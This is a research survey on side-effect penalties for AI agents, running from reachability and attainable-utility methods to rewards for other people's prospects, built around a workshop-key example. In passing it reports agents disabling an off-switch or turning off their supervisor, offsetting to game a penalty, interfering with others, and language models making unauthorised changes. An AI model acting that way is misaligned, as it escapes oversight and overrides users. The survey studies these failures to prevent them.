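# Protecting the future options of agents whose goals are unknown

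## The problem, and how side-effect penalties work

Side-effect avoidance is a branch of AI safety research. A side effect is a change that an AI system causes but that its task did not call for, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase that stands on its shortest route. Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers usually discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the program changes the world in ways the task did not need. One version penalizes the system for reducing what other people could still achieve afterwards, measured across many goals they might have because their actual goal is unknown.

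Suppose a robot has just finished a job in a shared workshop and is holding the only key to the storeroom, where the tools and timber are. It can walk back and hang the key on its hook, put it on a high shelf near the door, which is quicker, or leave with it in its pocket, which is quickest. Somebody else will use the workshop next and may want to build something, repair something, or just sit and read. The robot's designer wrote its objective long before and doesn't know what that person will want to do.

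The robot is the acting agent, the system whose behaviour somebody is designing. The next person is a bystander, someone the robot affects who is neither its user nor its designer. Where the key ends up determines the bystander's options, meaning the outcomes that person could still bring about.

The designer could subtract a few points for walking off with the key, but that penalty wouldn't cover the open pot of glue or the vice that now grips somebody's half-finished chair. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made this point early. A designer who worries about one vase can penalise breaking it, but a room holds many other things an agent could disrupt, and finding and penalising them all may not be feasible. The paper added that an objective which covers only the task gives no weight to anything else, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption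 for a tiny gain on the task, such as the few steps of walking the robot saves by keeping the key.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task is. Designers can usually specify the first part, since the task is the reason they are building the agent, but the second has to cover everything else that could happen. In the workshop, even a full inventory would not be enough, because which items matter depends on what the next person came to do, and someone who came to read does not need the key.

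Current language models have the same problem as the cleaning robot. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. Ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting, account for much of this. On unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs drops to 4.1%. In a typical task, the user asks the model to move a review meeting with outside partners to 11 o'clock, and the model makes an unauthorised change if it sends them all a new invitation. To count such cases, the benchmark's builders had to specify which changes were permissible in each task. They could do that for 201 tasks from 47 templates, but nobody can do it for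 every request that strangers might make of an assistant.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. The penalties below come from older work that tries to address side effects in the agent's objective.

### States, rewards and values

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process as its formal setting. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the key is, and what is on the bench. In each state the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. The agent then receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

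The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth about 0.35 now. The value function V gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each state onward if it follows a certain policy; the optimal value function assumes the best policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

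Much of what follows uses a special case in which the only reward is a single point for reaching some goal state. The optimal value of a state is then the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal. At γ = 0.9, a goal two steps away is worth 0.81, a goal five steps away 0.59, and an unreachable goal 0. Value here therefore measures reachability, which is whether and how quickly the agent can get from one state to another.

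### Task reward minus a penalty

Most proposals fit one template, which Lindner and colleagues write roughly as follows:

reward(s) = task reward(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here b is the baseline, the situation the designer compares the result of the agent's actions to. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state s and the baseline, and λ is a nonnegative weight.

The penalty's weight has to be high enough to prevent gratuitous damage but low enough to allow necessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate this with two agents that would each do something irreversible by default. One has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The other has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty should outweigh the second or two that the first agent saves by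 going through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette regardless of the reward.

Choosing the baseline has turned out to be surprisingly hard. If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalized for every departure from it, including changes the agent didn't cause. This gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and her co-authors built a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, agents under the two more refined penalties they tested took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

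The next candidate baseline is inaction, which compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere with the customer, but it creates a different problem, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase remains intact. Its best plan is therefore to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back.

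*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) eliminates offsetting with a stepwise baseline. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it. The drawback is that delayed effects can go unpenalized. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, by the next step the vase is going to break whether or not the agent acts. The usual fix is to simulate both acting and doing nothing some way into the future and compare the results there. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows a flaw in this fix. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of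 the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but one that people want. Lindner and his co-authors conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows this kind of offsetting but prevents the harmful kind. They also point out that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when driving on a motorway. Even so, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the typical baseline in this literature as a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

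### The three penalties the field started from

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, it can't return to the baseline and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In a test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it aside or, more quickly, push it into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. Neither push allows a return to the exact starting state, so this measure gives the agent no reason to avoid the corner.

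Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, looks at all states instead of one. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x, which is the largest expected γ^N that any policy of the agent can achieve. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 ), summed over every state y in the set of states S

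If a state was two steps away from the baseline and is now five steps away, it contributes 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22 to the sum. If the agent can no longer reach it, it contributes the full 0.81. Because of the "max", gains elsewhere do not cancel losses. A box in the corner puts many more states out of reach than a box to one side, and in the experiments the agent with this penalty took the slightly longer route and pushed the box aside, under all three baselines. The exact version requires computing reachability between every pair of states, which the authors concede is intractable beyond small grid worlds.

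Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published at a conference in 2020, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, numbered i. These are goals other than the task. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Both sums run over the auxiliary goals. The penalty applies to any action that changes how well the agent could pursue those goals, whether the change is an increase or a decrease. Penalizing increases matters when the agent has an off-switch. An agent that faces shutdown can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch raises its prospects for every auxiliary goal. A penalty on decreases alone would let it disable the switch without being penalized.

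Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. The method assumes that an action that affects the ability to pursue one goal often affects the ability to pursue others, even unrelated ones. Someone who goes hiking, for example, cannot get to the airport as quickly. If so, preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve the ability to pursue the right one, even when the right one is not in the set. Turner and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds, normally with 30 random reward functions, and found that as few as five were enough. The full method, with a planning agent and an accurate model of the world, got the best outcome in all five worlds. Relative reachability, in their implementation, failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt vase tests. They attributed this to its baseline and its failure to penalize gains, and expected it to pass with both changed. *Formalizing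 the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) later restated the penalty, dropping the scale and dividing by the number of auxiliary goals.

The scale makes λ easier to set. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the scale, and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job.

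The third proposal, the future-task reward of 2020, turns the penalty into a bonus. Side effects matter, on this account, because somebody may want the agent to do another task later in the same place. So the agent earns extra for leaving itself able to do one:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), summed over possible future tasks i

Each future task is to reach some goal state, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected γ^N for reaching it from s. The goal distribution F gives the probability of each task. The paper uses a uniform F, so every state is equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. The weight β has the same role as λ.

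This basic form brings back the sushi problem, because a future task might involve the sushi. The remedy is to give full credit for a task once the agent could do it as well as it could have from the baseline state. In a deterministic world, that means replacing Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b). In the example above, the agent now gets 0.59, compared with 0.81 for doing nothing. The shortfall is again 0.22, and Krakovna and colleagues show that in deterministic worlds this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

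The exact version avoided both side effects and interference in every world small enough to compute, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

### Whose abilities?

All three formulas measure the acting agent's own abilities. R(x; y) is a maximum over its policies, the Qᵢ are its prospects for the auxiliary goals, and Vᵢ counts the steps it would need. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) noted in *Be Considerate* that the general template can include other people's abilities, but the measures researchers had formulated covered only the agent's own.

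This focus on the agent's own abilities follows from the scenarios the methods were designed for. In the scenario behind attainable utility preservation, the designers notice that they wrote the wrong reward, correct it, and have the same agent carry on. In the future-task scenario, the same agent gets another job. In both cases the agent will do the next task itself, so its abilities are the ones to protect. They are often a good enough stand-in for everyone else's, because damage such as a broken vase affects what others can do as well.

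A key is different, because one party can have it only if another does not. Suppose the robot pockets the key, and the baseline is a world in which it hangs on its hook. The robot can still open the storeroom, and it can still walk back and hang the key up. R takes the maximum over policies, so it counts these options whether or not the robot ever uses them. Without discounting, relative reachability therefore gives no penalty for pocketing the key. With discounting, it gives a small penalty for the delay, about the same as for leaving the key on the bench in plain view. The future-task reward with a baseline gives the same result. Attainable utility preservation may even penalize the robot for returning the key. The robot is holding the key when it decides, so under the stepwise baseline doing nothing means keeping it, and hanging it up is the action that changes the robot's prospects.

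Amodei and colleagues had seen in 2016 where this leads. Avoiding side effects, they wrote, is a proxy for avoiding harm to the interests of others, and if everyone likes a side effect there is no need to avoid it. Acting on that means putting the bystander's prospects into the robot's reward, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues went on to do. For the workshop, the numbers are these:

| Where the key ends up | Extra steps for the robot | Chance of success if the person wants to build | ... to repair | ... to read |
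|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its hook | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On a high shelf | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| In the robot's pocket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The extra steps are in addition to the robot's quickest way out. Building and repairing both need something from the storeroom. The shelf gives even odds because some people can reach it and others cannot. The robot itself can get into the storeroom in all three cases.

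## Rewarding an agent for what others can still achieve

The table gives the robot's effort in steps and the bystander's prospects as probabilities, so a robot that has to weigh one against the other needs a way to convert between them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build a conversion into the reward. Their acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, where its episode ends and it can earn nothing more. Others act only after that, following fixed policies, and the acting agent can neither control them nor pay them to cooperate. The group's example is a kitchen that university students share, where each cook has to work with whatever the last one left behind.

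The acting agent doesn't know who will come next or what they will want, so the designer gives it a finite set of possible value functions and a probability for each (where those probabilities should come from is a separate problem). The value functions belong to other people, so V(s′) is the return one of them can expect after the agent stops in s′. The set can cover several people, several goals that one person might have, or a mixture, and the designer doesn't have to decide which. The next person can start in a different state from the one where the agent stopped, because V can average over their possible starting states.

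When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, its reward is:

reward(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) if s′ is not terminal

reward(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′) if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the task reward, and F(s′) summarizes what others can expect from s′. The group calls the weights α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent has its original objective when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and it ignores its own reward when α₁ = 0.

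### Three ways to count other people's prospects

There are three versions of F, where s₀ is the starting state:

Expected return: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Worst case: F(s′) = the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with a probability above 0

Losses only: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) )

In the workshop, suppose that building, repairing and reading are equally likely, that each extra step costs the robot 1 point, and that α₁ and γ are both 1. The robot's totals are then:

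| Where the key ends up | Expected prospects | Robot's total | Worst prospects | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its hook | 1 | α₂ − 3 | 1 | α₂ − 3 |
| On a high shelf | 2/3 | 2α₂/3 − 1 | 1/2 | α₂/2 − 1 |
| In the robot's pocket | 1/3 | α₂/3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the expected form, the robot pockets the key if α₂ is below 3, puts it on the shelf if α₂ is between 3 and 6, and walks to the hook if α₂ is above 6. At α₂ = 4, for example, the robot gets 1.67 points for using the shelf, 1.33 for the pocket and 1 for the hook. Under the worst-case form, it switches at 2 and 4 instead, because moving the key to the next better place raises the worst prospect by a half but the average by only a third.

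The worst-case form suits designers who fear rare disasters, but it doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. It also fails if one goal on the list is impossible from the start. Suppose the next person might want to bake bread, and the workshop has no oven. The worst prospect is then 0 wherever the key is, so the robot pockets the key however large the coefficient is.

With the losses-only form, the robot's behavior depends heavily on what counts as the start. If the key was on its hook at the start, the robot's behavior still switches at coefficients of 3 and 6. If the key was on the shelf, the robot gets no extra reward for returning it to the hook, so it puts the key back on the shelf at any coefficient above 3. If the designer sets the start at a point when the robot already has the key and the next person has no way to get it, the robot faces no penalty for walking off with it.

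Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the forms in a small grid with six agents and a doll. Each agent wants to play with the doll and leave through its own entrance, and loses 1 point per step. Without any extra reward, the first agent takes the doll with it when it leaves. They then trained it with the extra reward, using α₁ = 1, α₂ = 10 and equal probability on each agent's value function. With the expected form, it leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. With the worst-case form, it minimizes the distance for the agent furthest away. With the losses-only form, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

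### Gains that pay for losses

Agent 6 loses out under the expected form because that form uses only the average across goals. If an action improves the prospects for one goal by 0.6 and lowers those for another, equally likely goal by 0.5, the agent earns a bonus even though a person with the second goal is left worse off.

The losses-only form prevents this trade between two value functions, since nothing above the starting level counts, but it still allows the trade within a single value function. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted in their 2021 preprint, the best policy may still cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. The workshop robot could use up the timber and leave a few ready-cut boards, so that a builder is as likely to succeed as before. If a designer uses one V for several people together, one person's gain can also offset another's loss.

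The losses-only form also gives the agent no reason to improve on the starting state, even for someone who badly needs help. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests the conflict between avoiding side effects and helping others in a gridworld where vats stand between the agent and its goal, and a person may be trapped in one. When the task reward was combined with only a side-effect penalty, the agent rescued a trapped person in 0.3% of cases, because a rescue means breaking a vat. When it was combined with only an empathy reward, which estimates the other's situation from the agent's own experience of being stuck in a vat, the agent smashed nearly every vat even in a world where nobody was trapped. With both terms, it left 99.2% of the vats intact when nobody was trapped and rescued 99.8% of people who were.

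### How much care, and for whom

The group's most detailed measurements come from craft world, a grid modelled on Minecraft. An agent collects wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, makes a box in the factory, and leaves. A second agent then enters to make a box too. The key can go in only two places. The researchers trained the first agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01.

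At α₂ = 0 the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't make its box. Just above 0, the first agent drops the key off on its way out, which reduces its own reward little or not at all and helps the second agent a great deal. At higher values it hauls extra wood to the factory for the second agent and receives a 12-point penalty for doing so. The penalty is larger than the second agent's gain, so the average reward of the two falls.

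With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the agent maximizes the sum of the two returns, so no other weight can produce a higher sum. The sum falls when the weight on the other agent's return is above 1 because the agent will then give up more than one point of its own return to save the other agent one point. I think the more useful result of such an experiment is how small a weight was enough to fix the worst problem.

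All of this works because both agents measure their returns in steps. When people's rewards are on different scales, a coefficient of 1 favours the person whose rewards are numerically larger. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and concede that coefficients to correct for it may be hard to find.

A designer can also give each agent i its own coefficient, so that the bonus becomes:

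Σ αᵢ · Σ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′), summed over agents i and over the possible value functions j of each

In the group's example, three agents are heading for the same exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the acting agent gives agent 2 a weight of 0, it walks through the garden, and at a weight of 1 it walks around. At a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because agent 3 would otherwise walk through the garden later, and agent 2's loss would count as 200 points. The fence protects agent 2 by blocking agent 3's shortest path.

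Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, present the same reward as a route to pluralistic alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit the diverse values of the people it affects. They suggest choosing the coefficients by a fairness rule, such as counting only the person who is worst off or giving more weight to people with lower expected returns. Members of a group could also vote on a shared value function. The paper has no new experiments, so how these rules would change an agent's behaviour remains open.

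### Counting the skills that others can start

Sometimes a designer knows what people can do but has no numbers for how much they value it. For this case Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace value functions with skills. A skill consists of a policy, a rule for when it ends, and an initiation set I, which contains the states where somebody can start it. The bonus on reaching a terminal state s′ is then:

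γ · α₂ · Σ P(I) · [1 if s′ is in I, otherwise 0]

P(I) is the probability that the next agent will attempt the skill with that initiation set. If all skills are equally likely, the bonus is proportional to the number of skills others can start. A variant multiplies each term by a value function, so the bonus also depends on how well the skill would go.

In the experiment, five other agents each have the skill of fetching a package from a locked mail room. The acting agent fetches its own package first and then must leave the key in one of three places. Two of the five agents can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can reach the distant common area. With the coefficient α₂ set to 1, the acting agent leaves the key in Room 1, and 40% of the agents can fetch their packages. With α₂ = 5 it chooses Room 2, which raises the share to 80%, and with α₂ = 25 it walks to the common area,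 which raises it to 100%. The coefficient determines how many extra steps the acting agent will take to help the others. At 25, it will take up to 5 extra steps so that the last 20% of agents can fetch their packages.

A key within reach is no use to someone who doesn't know where it is. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend the idea of a side effect to changes in what others know or believe. They show that an existing method can avoid some of these effects in certain cases, and leave the rest as an open problem.

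### Agents that act at the same time

The bonus so far comes at the end, which suits a household robot that works while the residents are out. It does not cover an agent that carries a shared tool around all day and puts it back in the evening. For agents that act at the same time, the 2021 preprint adds a share of the others' expected reward at every step:

reward(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σ αᵢ · Σ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

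The designer now has to supply possible reward functions rᵢⱼ instead of value functions. The group tested this in craft world with both agents present and one key between them. The second agent followed a hand-written policy, and α₁ was 1.

| Weight on the second agent | What the acting agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
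| Between 0.011 and 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the acting agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, and the total stays the same.

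The experiments all use small, deterministic gridworlds in which the other agents follow fixed policies. These agents can react to what they find, for example by waiting until the key is back, but they never revise their policies in response to the acting agent's behaviour. The acting agent also faced very little uncertainty. In the doll and key experiments it didn't know who would come next, but every candidate had the same goal. In craft world it knew the second agent's value function, which the researchers had computed beforehand. The experiments therefore show that the reward produces considerate behaviour when the model of others is right. They provide much less evidence about people whose goals are unknown, and the researchers warn that an inaccurate distribution could make the agent harmful.

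### The incentive never to finish

The agent receives the bonus only when it finishes, so it may do better by never finishing. Suppose the next person's expected return is −20, only because they lose a point with each step. With α₂ = 10, the acting agent loses 200 points when it finishes. If it loses no points for its own steps, it can avoid that loss by wandering forever.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under three conditions: there is no discounting (γ = 1), the task reward is negative everywhere, and some policy is certain to finish eventually from any state. Every optimal policy under the expected form then finishes with probability 1. The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal policy might never finish, there is some state from which it runs forever with a positive probability, and since every step costs something, its expected return from there is minus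 infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite return, so it is better. (The argument also needs α₁ to be above 0, or the steps would cost nothing.)

The result can fail when rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.99, an agent that loses 1 point per step forever loses only 100 points in total, so it prefers that to finishing and losing about 198. This problem doesn't arise in the workshop table, because a chance of success is never negative, so finishing can only add to the robot's reward. Even where the proposition holds, it doesn't limit how long the agent takes, and the two-stage model doesn't penalize the agent for making the next person wait.

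### A weight or a limit

Caring coefficients make the agent weigh other people's prospects against its own effort. A robot with α₂ = 10 walks 3 extra steps to the hook, but if the hook were 10 steps away it would use the shelf. With a hard constraint, the designer instead sets a minimum level, for example that the next person's expected prospects must be at least 2/3, and the robot takes the action that meets it with the least effort.

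Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, works out when a penalty can replace a constraint. The title refers to neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI should care about people more than about itself, as a mother does with her child. In Balogh's small test world, people get thirsty, and a network can bring them water or get on with its own task. It earns 3 points for bringing water and loses a fixed number of points for harming someone. With a penalty of 1, the harmful choice scores higher once the network's own task is worth more than 4 points, and with a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,003. Balogh proves that if the agent's values for its actions lie between −M and M, a fixed penalty rules out every forbidden action exactly when it is larger than 2M. If the values have no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough. The considerate reward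 is weaker than a fixed penalty in one respect, because its penalty shrinks with the size of the loss.

Balogh's alternative is a veto. The network drops every action below an acceptability threshold, then chooses among the rest by its own values. If no action passes, it keeps the least harmful ones. The veto has to account for later steps, because putting off a request while the water is poisoned does no immediate harm but can leave only harmful choices a step later. Networks with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. However, the veto did not protect the supervisor. When Balogh added a switch that turned the supervisor off, networks often used it if the reward for their own task was high enough.

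A weight can also fail to produce the outcome a designer would accept. Suppose the shelf costs the workshop robot 2 extra steps instead of 1. Under the expected form, the robot then pockets the key when α₂ is below 4.5 and walks to the hook when it is above 4.5. No coefficient makes it use the shelf, but a constraint of 2/3 does. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a mathematical example with the same structure and argue that fixed weights are the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement. They add that constraints help with accountability, because lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, while anyone can see when a developer relaxes a stated limit. They accept that penalties may be more appropriate for soft preferences.

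Most of what a bystander might want seems to be a soft preference in this sense. A robot that could never lower anyone's prospects for any goal could not cut a board, just as a ban on irreversible actions would rule out making an omelette. A limit makes more sense for the few losses that no amount of task reward should justify, such as somebody being locked in. The designer then needs a fallback for situations where no action meets the limit.

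### Setting the weight

Designers who use a weight still have to find a good one. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding a weight that made a neural network about as sparse as required took seven full training runs. A weight that works for one task may also not work for the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of penalty weights in five environments. The upper bound was the largest weight that still left the agent more than 75% of its unpenalized return, which was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

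Another approach is to adjust the weight during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned weight that rises while the agent is over its limit and can fall once the agent is safely within it. The agent breaks the limit if the weight changes too slowly and becomes overcautious if it changes too fast.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is in use. They start from the penalty in attainable utility preservation, but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. After each step the weight changes as follows:

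new λ = λ + η · (loss − target)

The loss is between 0 and 1, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and η = 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten has a loss of 1. Overman and Bayati prove that, whatever situations come up, the average loss exceeds the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of steps. The proof assumes that a harmless default action is always available and that the system observes each loss.

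A test of the method used a text adventure game, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates of avoidable ethical violations were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. At the 15% target, the player scored about as well as it did without a penalty, but at 5% its score fell from 54 to 39.5.

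For the workshop robot, the hard part would be observing the loss. If the next person only comes to read, nobody finds out the key is gone, and λ gradually falls. The method also controls a long-run average, so Overman and Bayati do not recommend relying on it for very rare catastrophes.

### Beyond gridworlds

*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) applies a close variant of the considerate reward to larger simulations, in which robots take turns at tasks in homes with up to 50 objects and in a restaurant. Each robot picks the plan that minimizes its own cost now plus the expected cost of every robot's next task, including its own. This is the expected form with every coefficient set to 1 and costs in place of rewards. Computing the expected costs exactly is slow, so a separate neural network estimates them for each robot, and adding a robot means training only one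 more network.

In the restaurant, only the cleaning robot can wash dishes. A cleaner that plans only for its current task clears a table by putting the dirty bowl on the nearest counter, and the cook later has to call it back. The courteous cleaner washes the bowl first. Courteous planning cut total costs by 10.4% in the homes and 20.5% in the restaurant compared with planning for the current task alone. It cut them by only 4.5% and 6.7% compared with robots that considered only their own future tasks, so much of the benefit came from planning ahead at all. When calling another robot for help added no cost, courtesy brought no clear benefit.

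The robots in these simulations know which tasks the others may get and how likely each one is. Talukder and colleagues have not yet tried the method on physical robots, and no people take part in the simulations. The work is therefore stronger evidence that the calculation scales than evidence of what happens around strangers.

Language-model agents already share resources, and *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how they treat an agent that is stuck. In one setting, a model's jobs fill a shared computing queue with just enough capacity for the model to meet its deadline. A second agent then arrives and can make no progress unless the model pauses or cancels some of its jobs. Of five models, Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places, followed by GPT-5.5, and the gap between the most and least willing was 17 percentage points. Across the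 study's settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for other agents when helping them required less sacrifice. Cassel and colleagues measured only behaviour and did not train the models on a reward for what others can achieve.

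## Choosing which goals others might have

In the workshop, how much the robot has to care before it returns the key depends on w, the probability that the next person will need the storeroom. Moving the key from the pocket to the shelf adds w/2 to the average chance of success, and so does moving it from the shelf to the hook. The first move takes 1 step and the second takes 2, so the robot under the expected form starts using the shelf when α₂ exceeds 2/w and the hook when α₂ exceeds 4/w. When w is 2/3, these are the earlier thresholds of 3 and 6.

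The papers behind these methods give little guidance on choosing w. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues write that they did not try to work out how a designer could get a realistic distribution over value functions. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of future tasks to later work.

### Equal weight on every goal

A designer who knows nothing about the next person might give every goal the same probability. The result then depends on what the designer counts as one goal:

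| The designer's list | w | Robot uses the shelf above | Robot uses the hook above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, repair, read | 2/3 | 3 | 6 |
| Build, repair, read a novel, read a manual | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| Build, repair, read any of 100 books, each listed separately | 1/51 | 102 | 204 |
| Build (10%), repair (10%), read (80%) | 1/5 | 10 | 20 |

The top three rows all use equal weights. A robot with α₂ = 3.5 puts the key on the shelf if it uses the first list but pockets it if it uses the second, even though the workshop and its visitors are the same. Philosophers of probability call the equal-weight rule the principle of indifference, and the standard objection to it is that its results depend on how the possibilities are described.

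The future-task reward needs no list of goals, because its uniform distribution covers every state, but someone still has to decide what a state records. Suppose the storeroom holds one uncut plank. If the state records only whether the plank is cut, half of all states contain a cut plank. If it records which of 99 possible cuts was made, 99% of states contain one, so nearly all the goals in the distribution require the key. The distribution also gives equal weight to states that nobody would aim for, such as every possible pattern of spilled glue.

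Krakovna and her co-authors expect that protecting an agent's ability to reach single states will also protect many more complicated goals. For example, if an agent avoids breaking two different vases, a task that needs both vases is still possible. The argument seems weaker for goals about what happens over a period of time, such as an undisturbed afternoon of reading, because no single final state describes them.

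The distribution also affects whether an agent interferes with other people. The paper's smallest example has two states. Left alone, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't go back, as when a customer eats the sushi. The agent can also hold it in state 0. Under the basic future-task bonus, which has no baseline, the two choices are worth the following, apart from a term they share:

let it happen: γβ · F(1)

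prevent it: γβ · ( F(0) + γ · F(1) )

Preventing it is worth more than allowing it whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). At γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely to be the goal as state 0. Adjusting the weights is therefore a poor way to stop interference, and the paper uses a baseline instead.

### Goals drawn at random

The auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation are even further from anything a person wants, since each gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. Only five of these goals were enough for the method to succeed, which Turner and colleagues took as evidence that prospects for different goals are correlated. Otherwise, they reasoned, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random functions before one resembled "don't have side effects". Even a version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world,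 got the best outcome in four of the five worlds. It failed the off-switch test because its one-step comparison mostly missed a shutdown that came two steps later.

Those worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and noted that reachability and attainable-utility penalties needed further research before they could work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells. The task reward ignores the grid's fragile green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

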